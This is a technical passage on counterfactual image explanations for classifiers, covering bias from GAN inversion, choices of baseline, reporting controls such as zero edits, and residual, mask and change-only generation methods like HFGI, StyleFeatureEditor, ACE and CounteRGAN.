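The ordinary display mode in the same code nearly solves the problem. It prints the original, the reconstruction and the edited image in three rows, so a viewer can see in the middle row what inversion changed. But the code writes a probability only on the top and bottom rows, so the viewer can't see how much inversion changed the classifier's output. The bottom probability is also wrong under the default settings, because the code adds a difference in probability to a logit. It would label an edit that raised the probability from 12% to 90% as 0.23.

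### Using the reconstruction as the baseline

Subtracting s(x̂) instead of s(x) removes b from the effect size and is the right choice for measuring what an edit does. Cohen and colleagues likewise compare the edited image with the reconstruction in latent shift. The result, however, explains the classifier's decision on the reconstruction x̂ rather than on the original image x, which is the one the patient asked about.

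The classifier can assign an image and its reconstruction to opposite classes. Suppose an X-ray scores +0.4, which means "diseased", and its reconstruction scores −0.2, which means "healthy". The AttFind code from CAMP-eXplain-AI sorts images by the class of their reconstructions, so it would put this X-ray among the healthy ones and look for an edit that adds disease. An edit with an effect of +0.7 would raise the reconstruction's score to +0.5 and count as a successful flip. Compared with the original, however, the class is the same and the score is 0.1 higher, so a patient who wanted to know why the classifier found disease would get an image in which the disease is more obvious.

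Using the reconstruction as the baseline also hides poor inversion. If a method reports only e, a reconstruction that lost half the relevant features looks as trustworthy as one that kept them all. The interaction between the edit and the lost detail also remains in e.

### Leaving out images whose decision changed

Discarding every image whose predicted class changes after inversion ensures that each remaining explanation starts from a reconstruction with the same predicted class as the original. But it also biases the sample, because the discarded images tend to be borderline cases or hard to reconstruct.

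In Bertrand and Cardei's mammogram results, leaving out the 44 masses whose diagnosis changed with the VQ-VAE-GAN would lower the classifier's error rate from 27% to 23%, making the classifier look better than it is.

Filtering can also turn a harmless random shift into a bias. Suppose 100 images all have a score of −0.3, and inversion shifts half of them by +0.5 and half by −0.5, so the average shift is zero. An edit raises every image's score by 0.6, and there is no interaction.

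| | Score before the edit | Score after the edit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit applied to the originals, if that were possible | −0.3 | +0.3 | 100% |
| All reconstructions | half +0.2, half −0.8 | half +0.8, half −0.2 | 50% |
| Reconstructions with the same class as the original | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0% |

The filter keeps only the images that inversion moved away from the boundary. Their average shift is −0.5, and they make the classifier look less sensitive to the edit than it is. Real shifts vary more smoothly, but the bias has the same cause. An image close to the boundary passes the filter only if inversion moves it slightly towards the other class or moves it the other way.

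In an audit that compares groups, filtering can remove a larger share of one group than another. If inversion preserves 95% of the decisions for one group and 85% for another, the filter discards 5% of the first group and 15% of the second, probably including the second group's most unusual members. The audit should report both preservation rates before any other comparison.

### Using only generated images

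Starting from random codes avoids all of this and can produce combinations of features that are rare in photographs. But then none of the results are about real photographs, and a feature that the generator never produces will seem to have no effect on the classifier.

Denton and colleagues checked that the classifier behaves consistently on generated faces. They picked codes on the lines between the codes of pairs of generated smiling faces, and the classifier labelled 98% of the resulting faces as smiling. This suggests that its decisions don't change erratically within the generator's range, but it isn't evidence that the classifier treats generated faces as it treats photographs.

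Error rates on real photographs provide a partial check, because they need no generator. In Denton and colleagues' test set, the classifier wrongly labelled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without. It missed 4.1% of smiles on faces with heavy make-up and 9.8% on faces without, so it leaned towards "smiling" when people wore heavy make-up. These rates can't isolate make-up as the cause, since people who wear it differ from others in many ways. A controlled edit can come closer to isolating it, but only on generated faces. If both kinds of evidence agree, they support a claim of bias considerably more strongly than either does alone.

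### What a study should report

No single baseline does everything, so a study of real images should report enough for readers to calculate both. Four items would be sufficient:

1. **All three scores.** For each image, give s(x), s(x̂) and s(x̃). Readers can then calculate b, e and their sum. For a large collection, give the average and the spread of b and e, and the average absolute b.
2. **An edit of size zero.** Run the whole procedure with d = 0 and count how many images reach the target class. A success rate means little until readers can compare it with this number.
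3. **Decision preservation.** Calculate it before excluding anything, and separately for each starting class and each group in the audit.
4. **Excluded images.** Give the number and the reason, and show how the main result changes when the images are put back.

The zero edit has to go through the same steps as a real edit. For example, if the program draws new values for StyleGAN's noise maps each time, two images generated from the same latent code will differ slightly. The implementation from CAMP-eXplain-AI explicitly turns this noise off for AttFind but not for EigenFind, and it passes the image's label to the generator only for AttFind. A reconstruction made for one algorithm might therefore be the wrong control for the other.

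Here is how the results could look for 600 X-rays that a classifier has labelled healthy. The numbers are invented:

| | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Excluded | 0 |
| Labelled diseased after an edit of size zero | 48 (8%) |
| Labelled diseased after the real edit | 564 (94%) |
| Of these, still labelled healthy before the edit | 518 |

Reconstruction preserved the classifier's decision for 552 X-rays (92%). The edit moved 518 of these across the decision boundary, or 94%, which matches the headline figure. That figure was accurate, but 46 of the 564 counterfactuals came from reconstructions that were already across the boundary before the edit. The authors can now identify and label them.

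A zero edit doesn't control for repeated attempts or general damage to the image. EigenFind tries several directions on each X-ray, and every attempt is another chance to cross the boundary. Large edits may also damage the image in ways that affect the classifier. In another replication also called *[Re] Explaining in Style*, van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) found that FID rose with the number of attributes they changed, meaning the images became less realistic. Moving each code the same distance in random directions would show how many flips come from repeated attempts and general damage.

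The zero edit is too easy a test for some methods. The inversion-free method that Vishnubhatla and colleagues study leaves the code unchanged by design in a zero edit, so passing the test doesn't rule out errors that arise only when the requested attributes differ from those already present.

None of the 2025 and 2026 papers discussed so far appears to report all four items. Several contain part of what is needed:

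| Work | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025 | The algorithm scores the reconstruction before it starts editing | A flag when it returns that reconstruction unedited |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2025 | A check of the logits on unedited reconstructions | The actual figures and the number of images |
| Cao and colleagues, 2025 | A comparison of edited digits with their reconstructions | A comparable test of how well real photographs survive inversion |
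| He and Gori, 2026 | Reconstruction distances, and success rates after editing | The classifier's change in score from inversion alone |
| Žigutytė and colleagues, 2026 | Similarity scores for 1,000 unedited reconstructions per dataset | The same comparison using the classifier being explained |
| Bertrand and Cardei, 2026 | Decision preservation and changes in probability | Counterfactual edits, which were not part of their study |

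Kumar and colleagues have already made the necessary measurement and would only need to publish the numbers. The other editing methods would need little extra work. Scoring the reconstruction takes one more generated image and one more run of the classifier, while EigenFind's search already generates and scores 16 edited images for every X-ray.

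## Restoring the lost detail with residuals and masks

Scoring the reconstruction measures the shift b, but the counterfactual still has the wrong earrings or a missing zipper. Some methods restore the lost detail by adding the residual r to the edited image or by copying parts of the original over it. Others never reconstruct the photograph.

### Adding only the change to the original

The simplest correction keeps the original and adds only what the edit changed:

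x + (x̃ − x̂).

With an edit of size zero, x̃ = x̂ and the result is exactly x, however poor the inversion. For a linear classifier, s(x) = w·x + c, the score of the corrected image is

s(x) + w·(x̃ − x̂) = s(x) + e.

The reconstruction shift b no longer appears. The earlier smile example now gives −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 instead of +0.4, so the decision no longer flips. To flip it, the edit's own effect would have to exceed 0.8.

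With a linear classifier, there is no need to make the corrected image, because its score is simply s(x) + e. With other classifiers, its score is s(x) + e*, where e* is the effect of the same pixel change on the original. Comparing this score with s(x) + e is a quick check, since the two differ only by the interaction term. If they are close, the reconstruction was probably a good enough stand-in for the original. If they are far apart, the edit's effect may depend on detail that inversion lost, or the corrected image may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on, and someone has to look at the image to tell which.

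### Ghosts and impossible pixel values

The correction leaves the lost detail where it was in the original, which is wrong if the edit moves things. Take a row of four pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, in which a bright earring covers one pixel. Inversion dims the earring, and the edit turns the head, which moves the earring one pixel to the right:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
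| Original | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Edited image | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Corrected image | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ideal result | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The corrected image has two faint earrings instead of one bright one. Edits that change an object's size or cover something leave similar ghosts. For example, if inversion loses the eyelashes and the edit adds sunglasses, the correction draws the eyelashes on top of the lenses.

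Corrected pixel values can also fall outside the valid range. Suppose inversion adds a light patch with a brightness of 0.5 where the original has 0.1, and the edit removes the patch, lowering the pixel by 0.4. The corrected value is then 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Raising it to 0 makes the image valid but reduces the change from 0.4 to 0.1.

A ghost can also change the classifier's score, and e* will include that change. The correction is therefore safest for edits that recolour or retouch something in place, such as adding lipstick. It wouldn't help with the earlier example of the car whose brake lights disappeared in the reconstruction, because the edit brings the car closer while the correction restores the lights at the size and position they had when the car was far away.

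No published study appears to have used this correction to explain a classifier and tested the result. The closest example is the VAEs in Melistas and colleagues' benchmark, but the benchmark's composition test doesn't involve a classifier. When an edit leaves the predicted spread of each pixel unchanged, the formula for these VAEs reduces to x + (μ* − μ). This is the same correction, with the VAE's predicted means before and after the edit serving as the two generated images.

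Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested adding the residual in pixel space more directly in *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing*. They warped the residual to follow the movement of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and then added it to the edited face. The results still had obvious artefacts, which suggests that simple warping isn't enough, although they show the artefacts only in example pictures and don't measure them.

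### Restoring detail inside the generator

Wang and colleagues' own method, HFGI, adds the residual to the generator's intermediate features instead of the finished image:

1. Invert the photograph with e4e, edit the code and generate an edited image that lacks detail.
2. Calculate the residual r.
3. Use an alignment network to rearrange the residual to fit the edited image.
4. Use another network to turn the aligned residual into feature maps, and mix these into the early layers of the generator.

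At each of these layers, the usual features F become

gF + h,

where h contains the restored detail and g can weaken features that came from the inaccurate code.

The alignment network is hard to train because there are no photographs of the same scene before and after an edit. Wang and colleagues therefore distort each residual with a random change of perspective and train the network to undo the distortion. The network learns to correct shifts and tilts, but it isn't taught specifically how a cheek moves when a smile fades. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when an edit changes the viewpoint a lot.

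On 1,500 face photographs, HFGI reduced LPIPS to 0.127, from 0.221 with e4e alone. Thirty people compared edited faces and preferred HFGI's to e4e's in 84% of votes.

*StyleRes* (Pehlivan, Dalva and Dundar, 2022) shows that if the restored features don't change with the edit, removing a smile leaves traces around the mouth and turning the head causes blur. The method uses one network to find the features missing from the e4e reconstruction and another to adapt them to the edited image.

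To train these networks, they simulate edits by moving each code 40% to 50% of the way towards a random one. They generate the edited image, encode it again, reverse the move and compare the result with the original photograph. If the edited image has lost an earring, reversing the edit can't easily restore it, so training rewards keeping it. But a faint trace of the earring might be enough to restore it, and faint traces can affect a classifier.

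*The Devil is in the Details* (Bobkov, Titov and colleagues, 2024) introduces StyleFeatureEditor, which encodes each photograph as a W+ code and a block of intermediate features. The block contains about 2.1 million numbers, over 200 times as many as the W+ code, so it can record almost everything in the photograph. But changing the W+ code no longer edits the picture properly, because the block still encodes the unedited face.

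They therefore train a second network, the Feature Editor, to change the detailed block. The method also inverts the photograph with e4e, applies the edit to the resulting code, and calculates how the generator's features differ before and after the edit. The Feature Editor uses this difference to update the block. Like the pixel correction, this takes the change from a rough reconstruction and applies it to a more faithful representation. But the Feature Editor learns how to apply the change, so it can move or remove old detail instead of leaving a ghost.

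Bobkov and colleagues compared these methods on the same set of celebrity faces:

| Method | LPIPS | Mean squared error | FID, smile removed | FID, glasses added | FID, face aged | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4e | 0.199 | 0.047 | 51.2 | 119.4 | 68.5 | 0.03 |
| HFGI | 0.117 | 0.021 | 27.2 | 77.2 | 51.5 | 0.07 |
| StyleRes | 0.076 | 0.013 | 24.5 | 73.1 | 43.7 | 0.06 |
| PTI | 0.085 | 0.008 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 44.9 | 124 |
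| StyleFeatureEditor | 0.019 | 0.002 | 24.4 | 73.1 | 41.7 | 0.07 |

StyleFeatureEditor cut LPIPS to a quarter of StyleRes's value, but FID scores for edited images hardly changed. It was also far faster than PTI.

Bobkov and colleagues seem to describe their editing scores incorrectly. They write that they compared the edited faces with the same faces before the edit, but a method that changed nothing would then get a nearly perfect score. They probably compared the edited faces with real faces that have the requested attribute, as Pehlivan and colleagues did.

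An experiment without the Feature Editor supports this reading and shows why reconstructions of unedited images aren't enough to choose between models. Their LPIPS improved slightly, from 0.019 to 0.016, but edits stopped working and the FID for aged faces rose from 41.7 to 54.6.

Later work has tried to simplify the process or reduce its artefacts. *Gradual Residuals Alignment* (2024) aligns and adds the missing detail in stages. In *MambaStyle*, Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) feed the edit direction and the photograph's detailed features into one module, which they train on pairs of StyleGAN2 images generated before and after a known edit. They report a better balance of accuracy, editing quality and speed than earlier encoders, with fewer parameters.

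Both MambaStyle and StyleFeatureEditor can run a zero edit through the same networks as a real edit, so a zero edit is a suitable control for measuring b. But the main results for HFGI, StyleRes, StyleFeatureEditor and MambaStyle don't compare any classifier's output on originals and reconstructions. An LPIPS of 0.019 makes a large b less likely, but a classifier's decisions can still change when LPIPS is low, as they did on Bertrand and Cardei's mammograms.

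### Copying the original outside a mask

If an edit affects only the mouth, there is no need to use the generator's version of the hair. A mask m marks the pixels that may change with 1 and all others with 0. The combined image, or composite, is

m·x̃ + (1 − m)·x,

where each pixel comes either from the edited image or from the original. With a fixed mask and a zero edit, this equals x − m·r. The residual is gone outside the mask but remains inside it.

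In the smile example, suppose the classifier is linear, the edit changes only the mouth, and 0.6 of the 0.7 reconstruction shift comes from the eyes and hair. A mask around the mouth removes that 0.6. The composite then scores −0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5 = −0.2, and the decision no longer flips. If most of the shift came from badly reconstructed teeth, which lie inside the mask, the mask would remove little of it.

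*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses a mask in a method called ACE, which needs no latent code. ACE changes the pixels directly with an adversarial attack. Before each attempt goes to the classifier, a diffusion model adds some noise to the image and then removes it. This filtering removes the fine patterns that adversarial attacks normally exploit, so the attack has to make visible changes. Filtering also alters the image, so Jeanneret and colleagues keep the noise low so that filtering doesn't change the class by itself.

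The method then compares the result with the original photograph, marks the areas that changed most and widens them slightly to make the mask. A diffusion model redraws the masked areas in many small steps. At every step, the method replaces everything outside the mask with the original photograph, adding noise to match the level in the redrawn areas. The model can therefore match the new content to its surroundings, and the finished image is identical to the original outside the mask.

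Restoring the original image outside the mask barely changed the share of images that reached the target class. The share rose from 99.82% to 99.86% for a smile classifier and fell from 99.55% to 99.35% for an age classifier. Most of the changes outside the mask, such as altered hair, were therefore unnecessary. Small changes in the classifier's score could still have gone unnoticed, because nearly every image was already in the target class.

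Copying also makes some quality scores better than they should be. If the real images used to calculate FID, where lower is better, include the originals, the copied pixels match perfectly. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore also compared counterfactuals with photographs that weren't used to make them. For high-resolution faces edited to change a smile, ACE's score rose from 3.2 to 20.2, while that of their earlier method, DiME, rose from 18.1 to 27.7. ACE still scored better, but the gap between the two methods shrank by about half.

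They checked two of their findings on new photographs, without a generator. Many explanations that changed "young" to "old" had added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed. Other explanations suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones as evidence of a smile. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. These demonstrations are small, but new photographs have no reconstruction error. This check is practical whenever someone can make the suggested change in real life.

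### Who chooses the region

ACE bases its mask on what the attack changed, so the classifier largely determines the region. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues write in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2025) that this is also true of FastDiME, the method in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023).

Sobieski and colleagues choose which region of an image may change before they alter it. In their example, an earlier method had altered a photograph of a jay until the classifier labelled it a bulbul. It had changed the head, feathers, branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered. Their own method can restrict the change to the head or the body. It fills the chosen region using a model related to diffusion models that starts from a partly masked image, and the classifier's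 gradient steers the new content towards the target class.

They tried several ways of choosing the region on ImageNet photographs. An attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, can select the most important parts. A segmentation program can find the whole animal from its name. To simulate regions drawn by users, they also assigned irregular shapes to the photographs at random. These are the shares of images that reached the target class:

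| Region | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Most important 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shape, 10–20% of the image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shape, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Sobieski and colleagues present the results for random shapes as evidence that the method is versatile, but these results also limit what a successful explanation can prove. Because everything outside the region is unchanged, the new content inside it must have caused the flip. This doesn't show that the region was important to the original decision, since almost any large enough region would have worked.

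The region can also have a kind of reconstruction error, because the method partly erases the original content and redraws it. Some images could therefore change class even without steering from the classifier. A good control would be to redraw the same region with the classifier's gradient turned off and count how many images change class, but the main results don't include this.

Choosing the region by hand is useful for testing a specific idea. Sobieski and colleagues changed a classifier's prediction from "cat" to "tiger" by editing only the paws, and again by editing only the snout. But users who draw a region around what they already suspect won't discover that the classifier also relies on something else. Attribution methods reduce this problem, although they can miss important features too.

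Limiting where the edit can occur, without copying the rest of the image from the original, gives weaker protection. *TACE* (Rossi, Lopez and Comminiello, 2024) adapts OCTET to brain scans and mammograms. OCTET often changed the shape of the whole organ, so *TACE* allows changes only to the blob that moved most during the search and the blobs overlapping it. The LPIPS distance from the original fell from 0.26 to 0.13 for brain scans and from 0.33 to 0.20 for mammograms. The success rate also fell, from 95% to 84% for brain scans and from 99% to 83% for mammograms, so some of OCTET's flips had probably relied on changes elsewhere. The generator still draws the whole image, so detail lost in inversion can be missing anywhere in it.

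### Seams and changes that don't fit in a mask

A composite can have a visible seam. If the reconstructed cheek is slightly darker than the real one, the edge of the mask becomes a thin line that isn't in either image. This line may change the classifier's output, and the user could mistake that change for an effect of the edit. Blending the images gradually across the border hides the line, but can produce double outlines where their contents don't match. Redrawing the region based on the surrounding pixels, as ACE does, usually makes a smoother join, but it changes the content again.

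Some changes don't fit in a small region. Ageing a face affects the skin, hair and outline, and a change in lighting affects every pixel. If the mask covers the whole picture, nothing of the original remains and b returns in full. If it covers only part, the face may end up with an old forehead and a young chin. Moving an object requires a mask over both its old and new positions, and the generator has to fill in the background that the object had hidden.

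Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that explanations limited to one region can't show how interactions between objects affect a decision. For example, a driving classifier might respond to a pedestrian only when the traffic light is green, and editing only the pedestrian wouldn't reveal this.

### Generating only the change

A generator that receives the photograph and outputs only the change needs no inversion. Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2021), in *CounteRGAN*, produce the counterfactual as

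x + G(x).

If G(x) = 0, the image is exactly x, so there is no reconstruction shift. Training adjusts G to lower

E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] + E[log(1 − C(x + G(x)))] + penalty on the size of G(x).

D is the discriminator, and C is the classifier's probability for the target class. The D term favours realistic images, and the C term favours images that the classifier assigns to that class. Without the C term, G could output zero, since the original is already realistic.

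In one experiment, they turned 10,000 handwritten digits into fours:

| Method | Average rise in the probability of "4" | Realism error | Total pixel change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on pixels | 0.83 | 4.56 | 21 | 4.1 s |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.69 | 4.50 | 152 | 0.013 s |
| CounteRGAN | 0.80 | 3.95 | 79 | 0.013 s |

The test set included digits that were already fours, about a tenth of the total, so even a perfect method could reach only about 0.9. The realism error measures how poorly an autoencoder trained on real digits reproduces the image. Real test digits averaged 3.89, and CounteRGAN came close to that. Gradient search changed the pixels much less, but its results resembled adversarial examples. The ordinary GAN, which had to generate a complete image, collapsed and produced the same four for every input.

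The experiment doesn't show whether the method works on photographs. Nemirovsky and colleagues expect it to work on CelebA and ImageNet with larger networks, but leave testing this to future work. Adding strokes to a black background is much easier than changing the shape of a face, because G would have to erase the old features and draw new ones in exactly the right place.

Keeping G(x) separate from x guarantees an exact starting point. In *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, the network instead outputs the complete image, and training penalises differences from the original. This encourages the network to preserve unrelated detail but doesn't guarantee it.

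Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use no generator, objecting that generative methods explain one opaque model with another. To turn a scan labelled healthy into one labelled diseased, their method finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased and identifies a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that label. It then moves pixels in a small area of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the label changes. A clinician can choose the area, and the rest of the scan stays unchanged.

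The counterfactual image doesn't have to look like a real disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this acceptable for auditing, because a classifier that detects a tumour after a meaningless change has a fault worth knowing about. But a doctor can't learn from such an image which signs of disease the classifier recognises.

Their rectangular masks can also leave hard edges, which an optional last step smooths. The published algorithm runs this step after its final check of the classifier's label, so smoothing could change the label back to "healthy" without being detected.

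Neither approach has a latent space, so neither allows a latent traversal like Denton and colleagues' make-up edits. The classifier's target determines what CounteRGAN changes, so a user can't choose which attribute to ask about, and a new classifier generally needs a new generator. Multiplying G(x) by numbers between 0 and 1 gives a series of images, but this isn't a real traversal, because the image halfway from a seven to a four is a half-erased seven with the new strokes of the four drawn faintly over it.
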